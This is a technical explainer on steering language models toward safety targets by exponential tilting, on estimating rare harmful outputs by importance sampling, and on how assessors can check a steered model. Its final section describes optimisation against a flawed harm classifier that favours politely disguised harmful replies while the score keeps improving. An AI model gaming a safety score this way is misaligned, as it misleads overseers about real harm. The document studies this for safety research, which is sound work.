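The two losses are closely related. When the parameters change, the squared gap changes at 2(E_π[S] − m) times the rate at which the average changes. Dividing the loss by ρ then shows that each training step is a step of reward fine-tuning with reward λS, where

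λ = 2(m − E_π[S]) / ρ

depends on the current gap. In the four-score example with ρ = 0.1, this λ starts at −4.4. If the model can represent the tilt, λ shrinks to −0.50 as the average falls to 0.225. If the model responds too weakly, the gap stays large and so does the pressure to close it. The reward loss keeps λ fixed, so it cannot compensate in this way.

Both algorithms repeatedly draw a batch of outputs from the current model, compute each output's contribution to the loss, subtract the average contribution of the other outputs in the batch, and raise or lower the output's log-probability accordingly. The subtraction makes the gradient less noisy without changing its average. The score can be any program or classifier, since neither algorithm differentiates it. But the model must provide exact log-probabilities of its outputs or of the steps that produced them, which excludes image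 generators such as GANs.

The relax loss must be corrected for random error in the batch average, which inflates the squared gap, on average, by the variance of the score divided by the batch size. Near the solution of the four-score example, with batches of 100, this excess would be more than four times the true squared gap. It would also push the model to make its scores less variable, although the target constrains only their average. The algorithm therefore subtracts an estimate of the excess from each batch's squared gap.

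### Rare outputs and many constraints

In simulations, Smith and colleagues trained a small diffusion model whose outputs fall into two clusters. Training with either loss easily raised one cluster's share from 50% to 80%, given a suitable ρ for the relax loss and enough samples to estimate λ for the reward loss.

They then tried to halve the probability of one cluster, repeating the test with lower and lower base rates, which resembles lowering a harm rate that is already small. With batches of 100, both losses removed about 80–90% of the error when the base rate was 1 in 100, and about 50% when it was 1 in 1,000. In the second case, removing half of the error leaves the rate at 0.075%, compared with a target of 0.05%. The results were worse for rarer clusters.

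The researchers are surprised that training worked at all at that rate, because only about one batch in ten contains an output from the rare cluster. They suspect that larger batches would help. Lowering a rare harm is also difficult because examples become harder to find as training succeeds, whereas raising a rare outcome makes them easier to find. In a second test, they raised the rare cluster's share to 80%, and training met the target accurately from base rates as low as 1 in 1,000.

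For clusters rarer than 1 in 10, the relax loss also moved the model further from the base model than necessary. The same trade-off appeared with many constraints at once. The relax loss removed most of the error with up to 1,000 constraints, but its excess KL divergence grew in proportion to their number. Estimating λ from a sample usually fails with that many constraints, which rules out the reward loss. Even with the exact λ, the reward loss performed worse than the relax loss, which suggests that fixing λ is itself a weakness, as in the example of a model that cannot distinguish degrees of harm.

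### Proteins and animals

In the protein experiments, the relax loss could use all 99 flags. It reduced the distance from the natural mix of helices and strands nearly fivefold for Genie2 and about twofold for ESM3-open. The reward loss, with its 15 flags, reduced it by factors of 2 and 1.6. Training also increased the share of implausible structures, which for Genie2 reached 14% with the relax loss and was lower with the reward loss. Adding more noise during sampling is a simpler way to get more variety from Genie2, but it made 74% of the structures implausible.

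The image experiment was less successful. Smith and colleagues tried to make TarFlow, a 463-million-parameter model that generates animal faces, produce six wild animals in equal shares. Before training, 36% of the images showed lions and fewer than 7% showed foxes or wolves. The reward loss barely changed the model. The relax loss reduced the total variation distance from equal shares from 0.306 to 0.101 and raised the combined share of foxes and wolves to 33%, but tigers, which were already too rare at 12.6%, fell to 8.5%.

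Some of the new images blended several animals, and 8.3% showed none of the six, often a cat or a dog. The base model produced such images only 0.3% of the time, and the exact tilt would have left that share almost unchanged, so these defects come from the training and not from the target distribution. A developer who checked only the average distance from equal shares would have missed them and seen a threefold improvement.

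### Balancing gender in children's stories

The largest model in these experiments was Gemma-2-9B-IT, an instruction-following language model with nine billion parameters. Smith and colleagues asked it for short children's stories that begin by introducing a character with a given profession. Only 18% of the lawyers in its stories were female, compared with 41% of attorneys in the United States in 2024. Prompting it to make characters male or female with equal probability reduced the imbalance, but much of it remained.

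A simple program used pronouns, titles and first names to score each story +1 for a female character, −1 for a male one and 0 if the gender was unclear. The target average was 0 for each of eight professions. One set of added parameters, a low-rank adapter, served all eight professions, and each training batch contained 64 stories about each. The measure of success was the difference between the numbers of male and female characters divided by their total, averaged over the professions.

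For comparison, they trained the same model with the 2020 objective of Khalifa and colleagues, using the same estimates of λ and the same batch size. This removed about 81% of the imbalance. The reward loss removed slightly more at the same distance from the base model, and the difference was statistically significant. The relax loss removed up to 94%, but it moved the model further from the base model.

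The distance was still modest, with the KL divergences in both directions summing to less than 1.7 nats per story, or less than 0.01 nats per token. An exact tilt that raised the share of female lawyers from 18% to 50% would have a sum of about 0.49 nats. Smith and colleagues compared example stories from before and after training and saw no loss of quality, though reading examples is a weak test.

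Of six professions left out of training, four became significantly more balanced and two became less balanced. Training that improves the average on some prompts can therefore worsen it on similar ones. This matters for safety training, where nobody can list every prompt in advance. A rejection sampler would not have this problem, because it scores the replies to every prompt it receives.

Smith and colleagues recommend trying the reward loss first, since it needs no search over ρ, and turning to the relax loss with a full search if the result is unsatisfactory. For a safety ceiling their evidence favours going straight to the relax loss whenever the developer can afford the search. It more reliably reduces the gap, and the gap is what a ceiling limits. (The squared gap also penalises averages below the target, so a ceiling requires counting only the excess.)

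### Training for helpfulness under a harm limit

With a helpfulness reward r and a harm cost c, the target distribution is the tilt on r − νc with penalty weight β. Matching it requires finding ν before or during training.

Safe RLHF, introduced in 2023, finds the cost weight ν during training. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* describes the method as first training a reward model r and a cost model c on human comparisons, then alternating between two updates. The first uses PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, to change the language model to increase the average of r − νc minus the KL penalty. The second raises ν if the average cost exceeds the limit and lowers it otherwise, but never below zero.

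The two updates can oscillate. While the model is too harmful, ν keeps rising. By the time the average cost meets the limit, ν may be well above its correct value, so the model keeps getting safer and less helpful until ν falls again. Huang and colleagues point out that alternating updates need not converge even though the underlying problem is convex. A partly trained model also gives a poor estimate of how the optimal model for the current ν would behave, and finding the optimal model for every ν would mean training a language model many times.

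Their alternative is to compute ν from saved scores of base-model replies, by minimising the dual function, and only then to train, once. For the training they use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which works on pairs of replies. They take two replies y₁ and y₀ to the same prompt and label y₁ the winner with probability

σ( s(y₁) − s(y₀) ), where s = r − νc and σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)).

They then train π to predict these synthetic labels, with its own predicted probability defined as

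σ( β · log( π(y₁)/p(y₁) ) − β · log( π(y₀)/p(y₀) ) ).

The prediction is best when the two probabilities agree for every pair. Then β · log(π/p) equals s plus a constant that depends only on the prompt, so π is proportional to p · exp(s/β), which is the desired tilt. This training objective differs from both KL divergences but has the same solution if the model is flexible enough and the pairs cover the possible replies.

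### Predicted and achieved safety

With ν computed in advance, the reweighted base-model replies can also be used to predict how safe the tilted model should be. Huang and colleagues tested such predictions on Alpaca-7b-reproduced. They chose eight required changes in the average safety score, ranging from a permitted loss of 1.4 to a gain of 5.4, then computed ν for each and trained models with these values. The predictions matched the improvements measured on test prompts well, and the trained models nearly satisfied the constraints.

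The same safety model supplied the predictions, the training labels and the measurements, so the experiment shows that training can reach the average predicted for the tilt, but not whether people would find the replies safer. GPT-4-turbo, used as an independent judge, provided some evidence that they were safer. At any given level of helpfulness, it rated this method the safest of those compared, which included a model from Safe RLHF.

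A theorem shows that if the reward and safety models are slightly wrong, the loss in the objective and the violation of the limit are both of the same order as the errors. Those errors are measured on replies from the base model, so a safety model could have a small measured error and still be badly wrong about rare replies that the tilt makes common.

A variant called PECAN needs no separate reward or safety model. It trains one language model on comparisons of helpfulness and another on comparisons of safety, then uses each model's log ratio to the base model as its helpfulness or safety score. It performed slightly worse, which the researchers attribute mainly to errors in those log ratios.

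### Primal-dual preference optimisation

*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* reduces the number of models to train from three to two. The first is a helpfulness model π_r, trained by DPO on human comparisons of helpfulness. Up to a constant for each prompt, β · log(π_r/p) is then the helpfulness reward. In the tilt that the developer wants, β · log(π/p) equals r − νc plus another such constant, so harm can be written as

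c = (β/ν) · log( π_r/π ) + a constant for each prompt.

Substituting this formula into the usual model of human comparisons gives a loss for training π directly on pairs of outputs in which people have labelled one as more harmful, without a separate cost model.

The full algorithm alternates between training π with this loss and updating ν. To estimate the current model's average cost, it uses votes from several people on whether each sampled reply is safe and converts the share of "unsafe" votes to log-odds. This fails with few voters, because a unanimous vote gives infinite log-odds. The loss of helpfulness and the violation of the harm limit both provably approach zero as the numbers of iterations, votes and comparisons increase, provided that the comparisons cover the relevant replies. If they don't, a second algorithm collects new comparisons where coverage is poor.

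The experiments used simpler versions. One version kept ν fixed at 1, 2, 3 or 4, which is an ordinary penalty with no target harm level. Another started from the model trained with ν = 2 and adjusted ν using an existing cost model, which took less than an hour of extra training.

On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite false answers, both versions had better combinations of helpfulness and harmlessness scores than every other method tested, including PECAN. On a safety dataset, the adaptive version came second to Beaver-v3, a model trained with Safe RLHF. Safe RLHF needs considerably more memory and did not fit on the single 96-gigabyte processor that was enough for the fixed-ν version. The reward and cost models used for scoring also come from the Safe RLHF project, so the scores may favour Beaver-v3. Still, Safe RLHF also performed best in the tests of Lagrangian Reward Augmentation,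 so the newer methods are simpler to train but have not yet shown clearly better results.

*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (Zhang et al., 2025) extends one-shot dual alignment to several rounds and analyses the error that arises because a network cannot represent every distribution. Repeated rounds make sense for that problem because each one can correct ν for what the previous training achieved. For diffusion models, Smith and colleagues cite a primal-dual method by Khalafi et al. (2026) that is closely related to the relax loss, with experiments on up to four constraints.

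### Choosing between training and sampling

A trained model costs the same per output as the base model and needs no classifier while it runs. The number of outputs needed to recover the cost of training depends on the tilt. In the four-score example, rejection sampling needs about 1.2 draws per returned reply. If training costs as much as generating a million replies, and we ignore the cost of the classifier, training saves money only after about five million replies. For a tilt that raises a rare outcome from 0.1% to 50%, rejection sampling needs 500 draws per reply, so the same training saves money after about 2,000 replies.

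Rejection sampling is more exact than training. For a given λ, it matches the tilted distribution on any prompt, whereas training has left female biographies at 37% instead of 50% and made two professions in children's stories less balanced. The target is also easier to change with sampling, because the developer can compute a new λ from saved scores and use it immediately, while a trained model needs more training and new checks.

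Training is more attractive than a rejection step when the developer intends to release the model's weights or build on the model. Anyone who runs the weights can leave out the rejection step, but the effect of training is in the weights themselves.

Training can also be combined with sampling. Khalifa and colleagues suggest using Markov chain sampling to correct the trained model's remaining mismatch with the target distribution, though they did not try it. Rejection sampling could also help. Raising the share of female biographies from 7.4% to 50% takes 6.8 draws per returned text from the base model, but only 1.4 from their trained model, which already reaches 36.7%. The result is a tilt of the trained model, so it meets the target but keeps any other changes that training made. Recovering the exact tilt of the base model requires weighting each of the trained model's outputs by p(x) ·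 exp(λS(x)) / π(x), where p(x) is the output's probability under the base model and π(x) is its probability under the trained model.

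## Tilting toward failures in order to find and count them

A positive λ makes harmful outputs more common, which is useful for testing. A tester can tilt a model toward failures, study the ones that appear, and then reweight the outputs to correct for the tilt and estimate how often the base model would produce those failures. Statisticians call this importance sampling.

### The estimator

Let P be the probability of a failure under the base model. If a distribution q gives positive probability to every failure that p can produce, P is the average under q of a quantity that equals p(x)/q(x) for failures and 0 for everything else. For the tilt, p/q_λ = exp(A(λ) − λS). The tester therefore draws N outputs from q_λ and computes

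estimate of P = (1/N) · Σ 1[x_i is a failure] · exp( A(λ) − λS(x_i) ).

This estimate is unbiased for every λ, meaning that its average over repeated samples is exactly P. The choice of λ affects only how much the estimates vary. A simulator or a human reviewer can decide what counts as a failure, since S is needed only to set how often each output is sampled.

The tilted model is a practical substitute for the ideal proposal, which is the base model conditioned on failure. With the ideal proposal, every weight would equal P and a single draw would give the exact answer, but computing that weight requires already knowing P.

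### A failure four standard deviations out

Suppose scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a score above 4 is a failure. Then the failure probability P is about 3.2 in 100,000. Plain sampling needs about 100 failures, or roughly 3 million draws, to estimate P with a relative error of 10%.

Tilting with λ = 4 moves the mean score to 4, so half of the draws are failures. Here A(4) = 8, and a failure with score s gets the weight exp(8 − 4s), which is about 1/3,000 at the threshold and smaller above it. The squared relative error of the estimate is

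( exp(16) · P(S > 8) / P² − 1 ) / N ≈ 4.5/N,

so an error of 10% takes about 450 draws. Other values of λ give:

| λ | Share of draws that are failures | Draws for 10% error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.003% | 3,160,000 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 5,300 |
| 3 | 16% | 930 |
| 4 | 50% | 450 |
| 5 | 84% | 710 |
| 6 | 98% | 3,200 |
| 8 | 99.997% | 1,100,000 |

At λ = 8 nearly every draw is a failure, but the estimate is almost as poor as with plain sampling. About 89% of the base model's failures score between 4 and 4.5, and this tilt produces such scores only once in 5,000 draws. A sample of 450 draws usually contains none of them, and the estimate then averages about a ninth of the true value. To count failures, a tester should therefore put the tilted mean near the threshold, as Esscher did for insurance claims.

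The advantage grows as failures become rarer. A score above 6 has a probability of about one in a billion. Estimating that probability with a 10% error would take about 100 billion draws with plain sampling, but about 690 with the tilt at λ = 6.

### Estimating the normaliser

The weights require A(λ), which is known exactly for a normal distribution but not for most models. Estimating it from base-model draws can be harder than counting the failures directly. In the normal example, estimating exp(A(4)) to within 10% would take about 890 million base-model draws, because the average of exp(4s) depends on scores that the base model almost never produces.

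Small steps need far fewer draws. The ratio of the normaliser at λ + 1 to the normaliser at λ is the average of exp(s) under the tilt at λ. Multiplying the four ratios from λ = 0 to λ = 4 gives exp(A(4)) to within 10% from about 2,750 draws in total.

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, apply a more efficient version of this idea to complete texts. They sample from several tilts at once, pool the draws, and weight each text by its base probability divided by its probability under the whole mixture. These weights depend on all the unknown normalisers, so the researchers solve for the normalisers together. They estimate how often TinyStories-8M, a small language model trained on children's stories, writes a text that is very hard to read or has an unusually high or low probability. To sample from a tilt, they cut the current text at some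 point, let the model rewrite the rest, and accept or reject the result by the Metropolis–Hastings rule. Successive texts share their openings, so they carry less information than the same number of independent draws.

### When a tilt raises the failure rate

The normal example defined failure by the score itself. In practice S is a learned guess, and tilting toward it may not produce more failures. Khandait and colleagues give the exact condition, which is easiest to read in terms of odds:

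tilted odds of failure = base odds × E_p[ exp(λS) | failure ] / E_p[ exp(λS) | no failure ].

The failure rate rises exactly when the first average exceeds the second. Whether it rises can depend on λ. Suppose that all failures score 1, while 90% of non-failures score 0 and the other 10% are false alarms that score 3. A tilt with λ = 0.5 multiplies the odds of failure by 1.22. With λ = 2, the false alarms gain so much weight that the odds fall to 0.18 times their original value. The tilt raises the failure rate for positive λ below about 0.93 and lowers it for larger λ.

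A stronger condition on the ranking, called first-order stochastic dominance, removes this dependence on λ. It requires that, for every threshold, a failure is at least as likely as a non-failure to score above it. Every positive tilt then raises the failure rate, unless failures and non-failures have the same distribution of scores, in which case the rate stays the same. The theorem as printed covers every allowed tilt, but the proof works only for λ ≥ 0, and a negative tilt has the opposite effect. Dominance is sufficient but not necessary. It fails in the example with false alarms, where λ = 0.5 still raises the failure rate.

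The strongest condition is separation, where the lowest failure score exceeds the highest non-failure score by some gap g. The bound from the discussion of reachable targets then applies, and the failure rate tends to 1 as λ grows. For a failure with a probability of one in a million and a gap of 1, λ ≈ 13.8 is enough to make half of the outputs failures. The paper states this condition correctly in the proposition that proves the bound, but two later corollaries compare the lowest failure score with the *lowest* non-failure score. The example with false alarms passes the second corollary's printed test, since 1 is greater than 0, yet strong tilts drive its failure rate to zero. (An assumption earlier in the paper also has its inequality reversed.)

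Khandait and colleagues also restate the result that, for λ ≥ 0, the tilt stays as close as possible in KL divergence to the base model while meeting a minimum average failure score. This doesn't guarantee that it finds the most failures or gives the most accurate count.

### Searching for failures in vehicle simulations

Their method, DiffTilt, searches for control inputs that make a simulated vehicle violate a specification. They first train a diffusion model on pairs of inputs and the resulting traces, such as speed over time. A search then runs as follows:

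1. Draw a small batch from the untilted model and simulate it.
2. Train a network to predict how close each pair comes to a failure, and use it as the score.
3. Generate candidates by guiding the diffusion model toward high scores.
4. Pick one candidate with probability proportional to exp(λS), and simulate its input.
5. If it doesn't fail, add the result to the data, retrain the score and return to step 3.

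The guidance is a form of diffusion posterior sampling, so the candidates follow the tilt only approximately, and step 4 tilts them again. This doesn't matter for finding failures, because the simulator checks each input, but it would matter for counting them, because the weights depend on the probability with which the search produced each candidate. Khandait and colleagues do not estimate how often failures occur.

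They argue that modelling inputs and traces together helps when a failure needs both a rare input and a rare response to it. A tester who can choose only the inputs can't push the failure rate above the rate for the worst input, whereas a joint tilt also reweights the responses. This advantage disappears when the input determines the trace, as it does in their simulators, because the joint tilt then reduces to a tilt over inputs. Even then, the joint model provides a gradient without the need to differentiate the simulator.

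The experiments compared DiffTilt with FReaK, which fits a linear approximation of the system and searches it by linear programming. Each method had ten runs per task. The table shows how many runs succeeded on a selection of tasks, with the average number of simulations in the successful runs in brackets. DiffTilt had 4,000 training examples and an initial batch of 16.

| Failure to find | FReaK | DiffTilt |
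|---|---|---|
| Transmission: reach 120 mph within 20 seconds | 10 (4.8) | 0 |
| Transmission: leave first gear within 2.5 seconds | 10 (8.7) | 0 |
| Transmission: reach 4,750 rpm within 10 seconds | 10 (2.1) | 10 (10.6) |
| Five cars: last two stay bunched for 30 seconds | 10 (176.7) | 3 (25.3) |
| Five cars: any gap falls to 7.5 units | 10 (110.5) | 10 (18.1) |
| Tractor-trailer: reach goal, loose tolerance | 8 (98.1) | 10 (19.8) |
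| Tractor-trailer: reach goal, tight tolerance | 1 (133) | 10 (30.9) |
| Tractor-trailer: reach goal, random obstacles | 1 (110) | 10 (44.9) |
| Tractor-trailer: wide parking space | 10 (26.8) | 10 (56.3) |

(In the tractor-trailer tasks, the specification is that the vehicle never reaches its goal, so a successful manoeuvre counts as the failure.)

DiffTilt was worse on the transmission, where it never found a violation for fourth gear. Gears change in discrete jumps, so many different inputs receive the same score and the gradient gives no direction. DiffTilt did best on the tractor-trailer in open or cluttered spaces. Part of that advantage comes from a more informative score, the cost of the whole trajectory, which FReaK cannot use.

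Several of these numbers are weak evidence about the effect of tilting. On the 4,750 rpm task, the average of 10.6 simulations is below the 16 untilted draws that start each search, so at least some runs found a failure before any tilting. The results tables include no runs without a tilt. On the bunched-cars task, DiffTilt stopped after at most 46 simulations, so its low average partly reflects the cutoff. Coverage of the training data also mattered, since successes on the tight-tolerance and random-obstacle tasks fell from ten to zero when the training set had 500 examples instead of 4,000.

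### Missed failures and errors in the model

A count from a tilted sample can be far too low while appearing precise. In the normal example, there could also be a second kind of failure that occurs once in 10,000 outputs and is unrelated to the score. The true failure rate would then be about 13 in 100,000. The tilt with λ = 4 leaves the second kind as rare as before, so 450 draws would contain none about 96% of the time. In that case, the tester would report a failure rate of about 3.2 in 100,000, a quarter of the true rate, and an error of 10%.

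Even if a missed failure appears, it typically raises the estimate by only about 2%, because its score is usually near 4, so its weight is small. The estimator remains unbiased only because of very rare samples with very large weights. For example, a missed failure with a score of 0 would have a weight of about 3,000 and raise the estimated probability to 6.6.

Drawing half of the sample from the base model and weighting by the mixture prevents enormous weights, since no weight can then exceed 2, but it doesn't make the missed failures easier to find. A tester can put an upper bound on their rate only by plain sampling. About three of them would appear in 30,000 untilted draws, and finding none would suggest that their total rate is below about 1 in 10,000.

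Strong tilts also magnify errors in a generative model that stands in for the real world, as Khandait and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a driving model produces a physically impossible scene once in a million draws, and that scene scores 3 higher than every other scene. At λ = 1 it makes up about 20 in a million scenes, and at λ = 5 about 77% of them. The weights can undo the tilt, but they recover the driving model's rate of one in a million, although the real rate is zero. In Khandait and colleagues' experiments, values of λ above 100 consistently made the search worse. Model error is a smaller problem when the generative model is itself the system under test, as with a language model, though the prompts may still be unrepresentative.

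### Counting rare outputs of language models

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, created a benchmark where the true probabilities are known. A small transformer receives random strings of tokens, and the task is to estimate how often it picks a given token as the most likely next one. They ran about 4.3 billion random inputs to find tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method then had about 65,000 model calls per estimate, too few for plain sampling to find most of these events even once.

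Two of their methods tilt the distribution of inputs. One tilts the whole input by the target token's logit and samples with a Metropolis–Hastings chain. The other tilts each position separately, using gradients to estimate how much each possible token raises that logit. It keeps the positions independent, which makes the weights easy to compute exactly but ignores interactions between tokens.

A third method, quadratic logit decomposition, splits the model's internal activations into two uncorrelated parts and recombines parts from different inputs, which turns 65,000 samples into 4.3 billion synthetic ones. It does not look for inputs that trigger the event. The method gives the right answer only if the two parts are independent.

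Wu and Hilton report squared errors in log-probability, which convert to the following typical error factors:

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 13 | 14 | 14 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 7.1 | 9.2 | 9.3 |
| Tilt on each position | 4.4 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Tilt on the whole input | 6.1 | 5.9 | 5.3 |

The tilts are clearly better than guessing, but their estimates are typically wrong by a factor of five, far more than the 10% error in the normal example. Tilting the whole input worked better on the largest model, probably because interactions between tokens matter more there. These figures also somewhat overstate the methods' accuracy, since the researchers first adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to known probabilities. A tester facing an unknown failure rate could not make this adjustment.

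*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared the methods on the same benchmark without this adjustment. For the rarest tokens, the tilting methods often found no triggering input and returned an estimate of zero. Quadratic logit decomposition gave estimates that were too high, especially for the rarest tokens. The paper's own method splits a rare event into a series of more common ones. It estimates how often activations pass a first threshold, then how often those pass a higher one, and multiplies the results. This method was less biased than quadratic logit decomposition, but its errors varied more from token to token.

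Which of the two methods is better depends on how much worse it is to underestimate than to overestimate. When both errors counted about equally, the new method was more accurate on the one-layer and four-layer models, and the two were about equally accurate on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, quadratic logit decomposition did better because it tends to overestimate. The benchmark is imprecise at very low probabilities, since a probability of one in a billion rests on about four observed cases and has a relative error of about 48%. Parulekar and Liu note that nobody has tested whether these results hold for models of modern size.

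A method that must find a failure in order to count it can also miss failures whose probability is easy to estimate in other ways. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input that produces a particular hash is computationally infeasible, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

The benchmark covers single tokens chosen without randomness, whereas a safety tester usually cares about complete replies. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability that a model gives a harmful reply to a fixed query. The method samples from a second model that produces such replies more often, and weights each reply by the ratio of its probabilities under the two models. These probabilities can be computed directly, so there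 is no normaliser to estimate. The estimate is unbiased if the second model can produce everything the first can, and its accuracy then depends on the variance of the weighted results. According to Parulekar and Liu, the method needs far fewer samples than plain sampling. Each estimate applies to only one query, but Dorman and colleagues suggest combining such estimates with a 2025 method by Jones and co-authors, which extrapolates from a small set of test prompts to the much larger number a deployed model receives.

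## Judging whether the steered model is safer

Suppose an outside assessor receives a steered model and the developer's claim that its average harm score is 0.20. The claim could be false if the developer estimated λ badly or training missed the target. Even if the claim is true, the classifier may be wrong about which replies are harmful.

### What to measure

An assessor needs at least five measurements:

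- the average score on fresh prompts, which the developer used neither to compute λ nor to train, with a confidence interval
- the KL divergence from the base model per reply, next to λm − A(λ), the smallest divergence that could give this average
- the whole distribution of scores, especially the share of replies at the worst levels
- harm as judged by people, or by a model that shares no training data with the classifier
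- usefulness, including accuracy and how often the model refuses harmless requests

In the four-score example, the scores have a standard deviation of 0.49 after tilting, so a sample of 1,000 replies estimates the average to within about 0.03. The measured average would have to be about 0.175 or lower to show with 95% confidence that the true average is at most 0.20.

These figures assume one reply per prompt. With K prompts and I replies to each, the squared standard error is B/K + W/(K·I), where B is the variance between the prompts' average scores and W is the average variance within a prompt. If B and W are equal, 100 prompts with 10 replies each give an interval of ±0.07, more than twice as wide as 1,000 prompts with one reply each. Checking the average therefore takes many prompts, even though computing λ takes many replies per prompt.

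The independent judge should spend much of its time on replies the classifier rates as safe, because any harmful replies the classifier misses are among them. If people read 300 of these replies, chosen at random, and find none harmful, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of replies rated safe are harmful.

### What a met average leaves open

In the four-score example, the tilt reduces the share of replies scoring 3 from 2% to 0.39%, but an average of 0.20 does not by itself guarantee any reduction. By Markov's inequality, if scores are never negative, the share of replies scoring s or more is at most the average divided by s. With an average of 0.20, up to 6.7% of replies could score 3, more than three times the base model's 2%.

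A low KL divergence narrows this range, but perhaps not enough. A model with probabilities 0.858, 0.104, 0.018 and 0.020 for the four scores also averages 0.20. It produces the worst replies as often as the base model and meets the target by producing fewer of the milder ones. Its KL divergence from the base model is 0.080 nats, compared with 0.058 for the tilt. By the Pythagorean identity, the extra 0.022 nats is its divergence from the exact tilt. An assessor who compares the measured divergence with the minimum would therefore notice a change beyond what the target required.

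A developer can constrain the tail instead of the average. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average score of the worst replies, such as the worst 5%. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes how earlier researchers put it into reward fine-tuning, by maximising the average over the worst fraction of replies to each prompt. For harm scores, the CVaR of the worst share α is

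the smallest value of t + E[ max(S − t, 0) ] / α, over all t.

A ceiling c on CVaR therefore holds whenever some threshold t satisfies E[max(S − t, 0)] ≤ α(c − t). For a fixed t this is an ordinary mean constraint, so the closest distribution is again a tilt, with max(S − t, 0) as its score. The table gives the smallest KL divergence for several requirements on the four-score model:

| Requirement | KL(q\|\|p), in nats | Average score | Average of worst 5% | Share at score 3 |
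|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0 | 0.42 | 2.40 | 2% |
| Average of 0.20 | 0.058 | 0.20 | 1.73 | 0.39% |
| Worst 5% average at most 1.5 | 0.047 | 0.27 | 1.50 | 0.14% |
| At most 0.1% at score 3 | 0.016 | 0.37 | 2.02 | 0.1% |
| No reply at score 3 | 0.020 | 0.37 | 2.00 | 0 |
| Average of 0.20, no reply at score 3 | 0.062 | 0.20 | 1.63 | 0 |
| No reply above score 1 | 0.105 | 0.22 | 1.00 | 0 |

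Limiting replies in the worst class, score 3, adds little KL divergence because they are rare. A developer who has already steered the model to an average of 0.20 can ban score 3 altogether with another 0.004 nats, and so has little reason to rely on the average alone. But the ban covers only the replies that the classifier recognises as score 3, and confirming that even a limit of 0.1% holds takes about 3,000 replies with none at score 3.

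Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B for helpfulness and compared a limit on average cost (Safe RLHF) with a requirement on the whole distribution of costs. This requirement adds up the improvements over the starting model at each quantile, with weights that can favour the tail. It counts only the quantiles that improve, so a model can pass while getting worse at others.

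Scored by the cost model used in training, the starting model gave safe replies 55% of the time, Safe RLHF 93% and the version with CVaR weights 97%. The CVaR version was less helpful than Safe RLHF and had a higher average cost, but its cost in the tail was lower. A version that targeted a single high quantile gave safe replies only 88% of the time, with a standard deviation of 10 points over three training runs. The choice of tail measure therefore matters, but three runs are too few to rank the closer variants.

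### Predicting side effects

Let f be any other property of a reply, such as its length or whether it is a refusal. Its average under the tilt is E_p[f · exp(λS)] / E_p[exp(λS)]. Differentiating this ratio gives

d/dλ E_{q_λ}[f] = E_{q_λ}[f·S] − E_{q_λ}[f] · E_{q_λ}[S] = Cov_{q_λ}(f, S).

The derivative of the average of f with respect to λ is the covariance of f and the score S. Lowering λ therefore makes properties that accompany high scores rarer and those that accompany low scores more common. Dividing this covariance by the variance of S gives the change in the average of f per unit change in the average score, which is the slope of a regression of f on S. With many prompts, the covariance is computed among replies to the same prompt, then averaged over prompts.

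An exact downward tilt never raises the share of replies scoring above any threshold, because if f is a flag for scoring above the threshold, its covariance with S is never negative. A trained model with the same average may raise that share. For example, probabilities of 0.90, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.03 for scores 0 to 3 also give an average score of 0.20, but they raise the share at score 3 from 2% to 3%.

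Consider again the prompt whose replies were flat refusals, ordinary answers, borderline answers and clearly harmful answers, with harm probabilities of 0.001, 0.02, 0.5 and 0.98. Suppose that they average 20, 150, 300 and 400 words. Refusals have a covariance of −0.033 with the score, and length has a covariance of 21.0. Lowering the average harm probability from 0.110 to 0.05 takes λ ≈ −1.56, and multiplying gives a rough prediction:

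| | Base model | Predicted from the base covariance | Exact tilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 30% | 35.1% | 33.7% |
| Average length, in words | 139 | 106 | 117 |

The prediction overstates both effects because the covariances shrink as the tilt increases. Averaging the covariances at the start and the end gives 33.9% and 116 words. A developer who has saved the base model's replies can skip the approximation and compute the weighted average of f, using the same weights exp(λS) used to find λ. If a trained model refuses much more often than this calculation predicts, the extra refusals come from training, not from the target.

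### When the score is partly wrong

Write the learned score as true harm plus an error, S = H + E. The covariance rule then gives

d/dλ E_{q_λ}[H] = Var(H) + Cov(H, E),

with both terms taken under the tilt. Lowering λ reduces true harm as long as this sum is positive. It increases true harm when the error is so strongly negative for harmful replies that the covariance outweighs the variance. Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, states the same condition for rewards: the learned score keeps improving under a stronger tilt while true value stalls or falls, if true value no longer has a positive covariance with the score.

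The simplest case is an error that is independent of true harm. If both are normally distributed, a fraction

Var(H) / ( Var(H) + Var(E) )

of the measured improvement is real. With equal variances, a developer who lowers the average score by 1 has lowered true harm by 0.5. The tilt wastes half of its effort selecting favourable errors, but true harm never rises. The size of an error says little without its relationship to harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a constant error, which leaves the ranking of outputs correct and matters only if the developer has set a target for the average.

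Errors that depend on the kind of reply are more dangerous. Suppose that 89% of replies are harmless and score 1, 10% are openly harmful and score 3, and 1% are harmful replies in such polite, technical language that the classifier scores them 0:

| λ | Average score | True harm rate | KL(q\|\|p), in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.19 | 11.0% | 0 |
| −0.5 | 1.06 | 5.6% | 0.028 |
| −1 | 1.00 | 4.4% | 0.072 |
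| −2 | 0.93 | 7.8% | 0.180 |
| −3 | 0.82 | 18.4% | 0.464 |

At first, the tilt removes openly harmful replies. By λ = −1 few are left, and a stronger tilt mainly replaces harmless answers with disguised harmful ones. The average score, which the developer optimised, falls throughout, so the developer can't tell from it that the model has started to become less safe.

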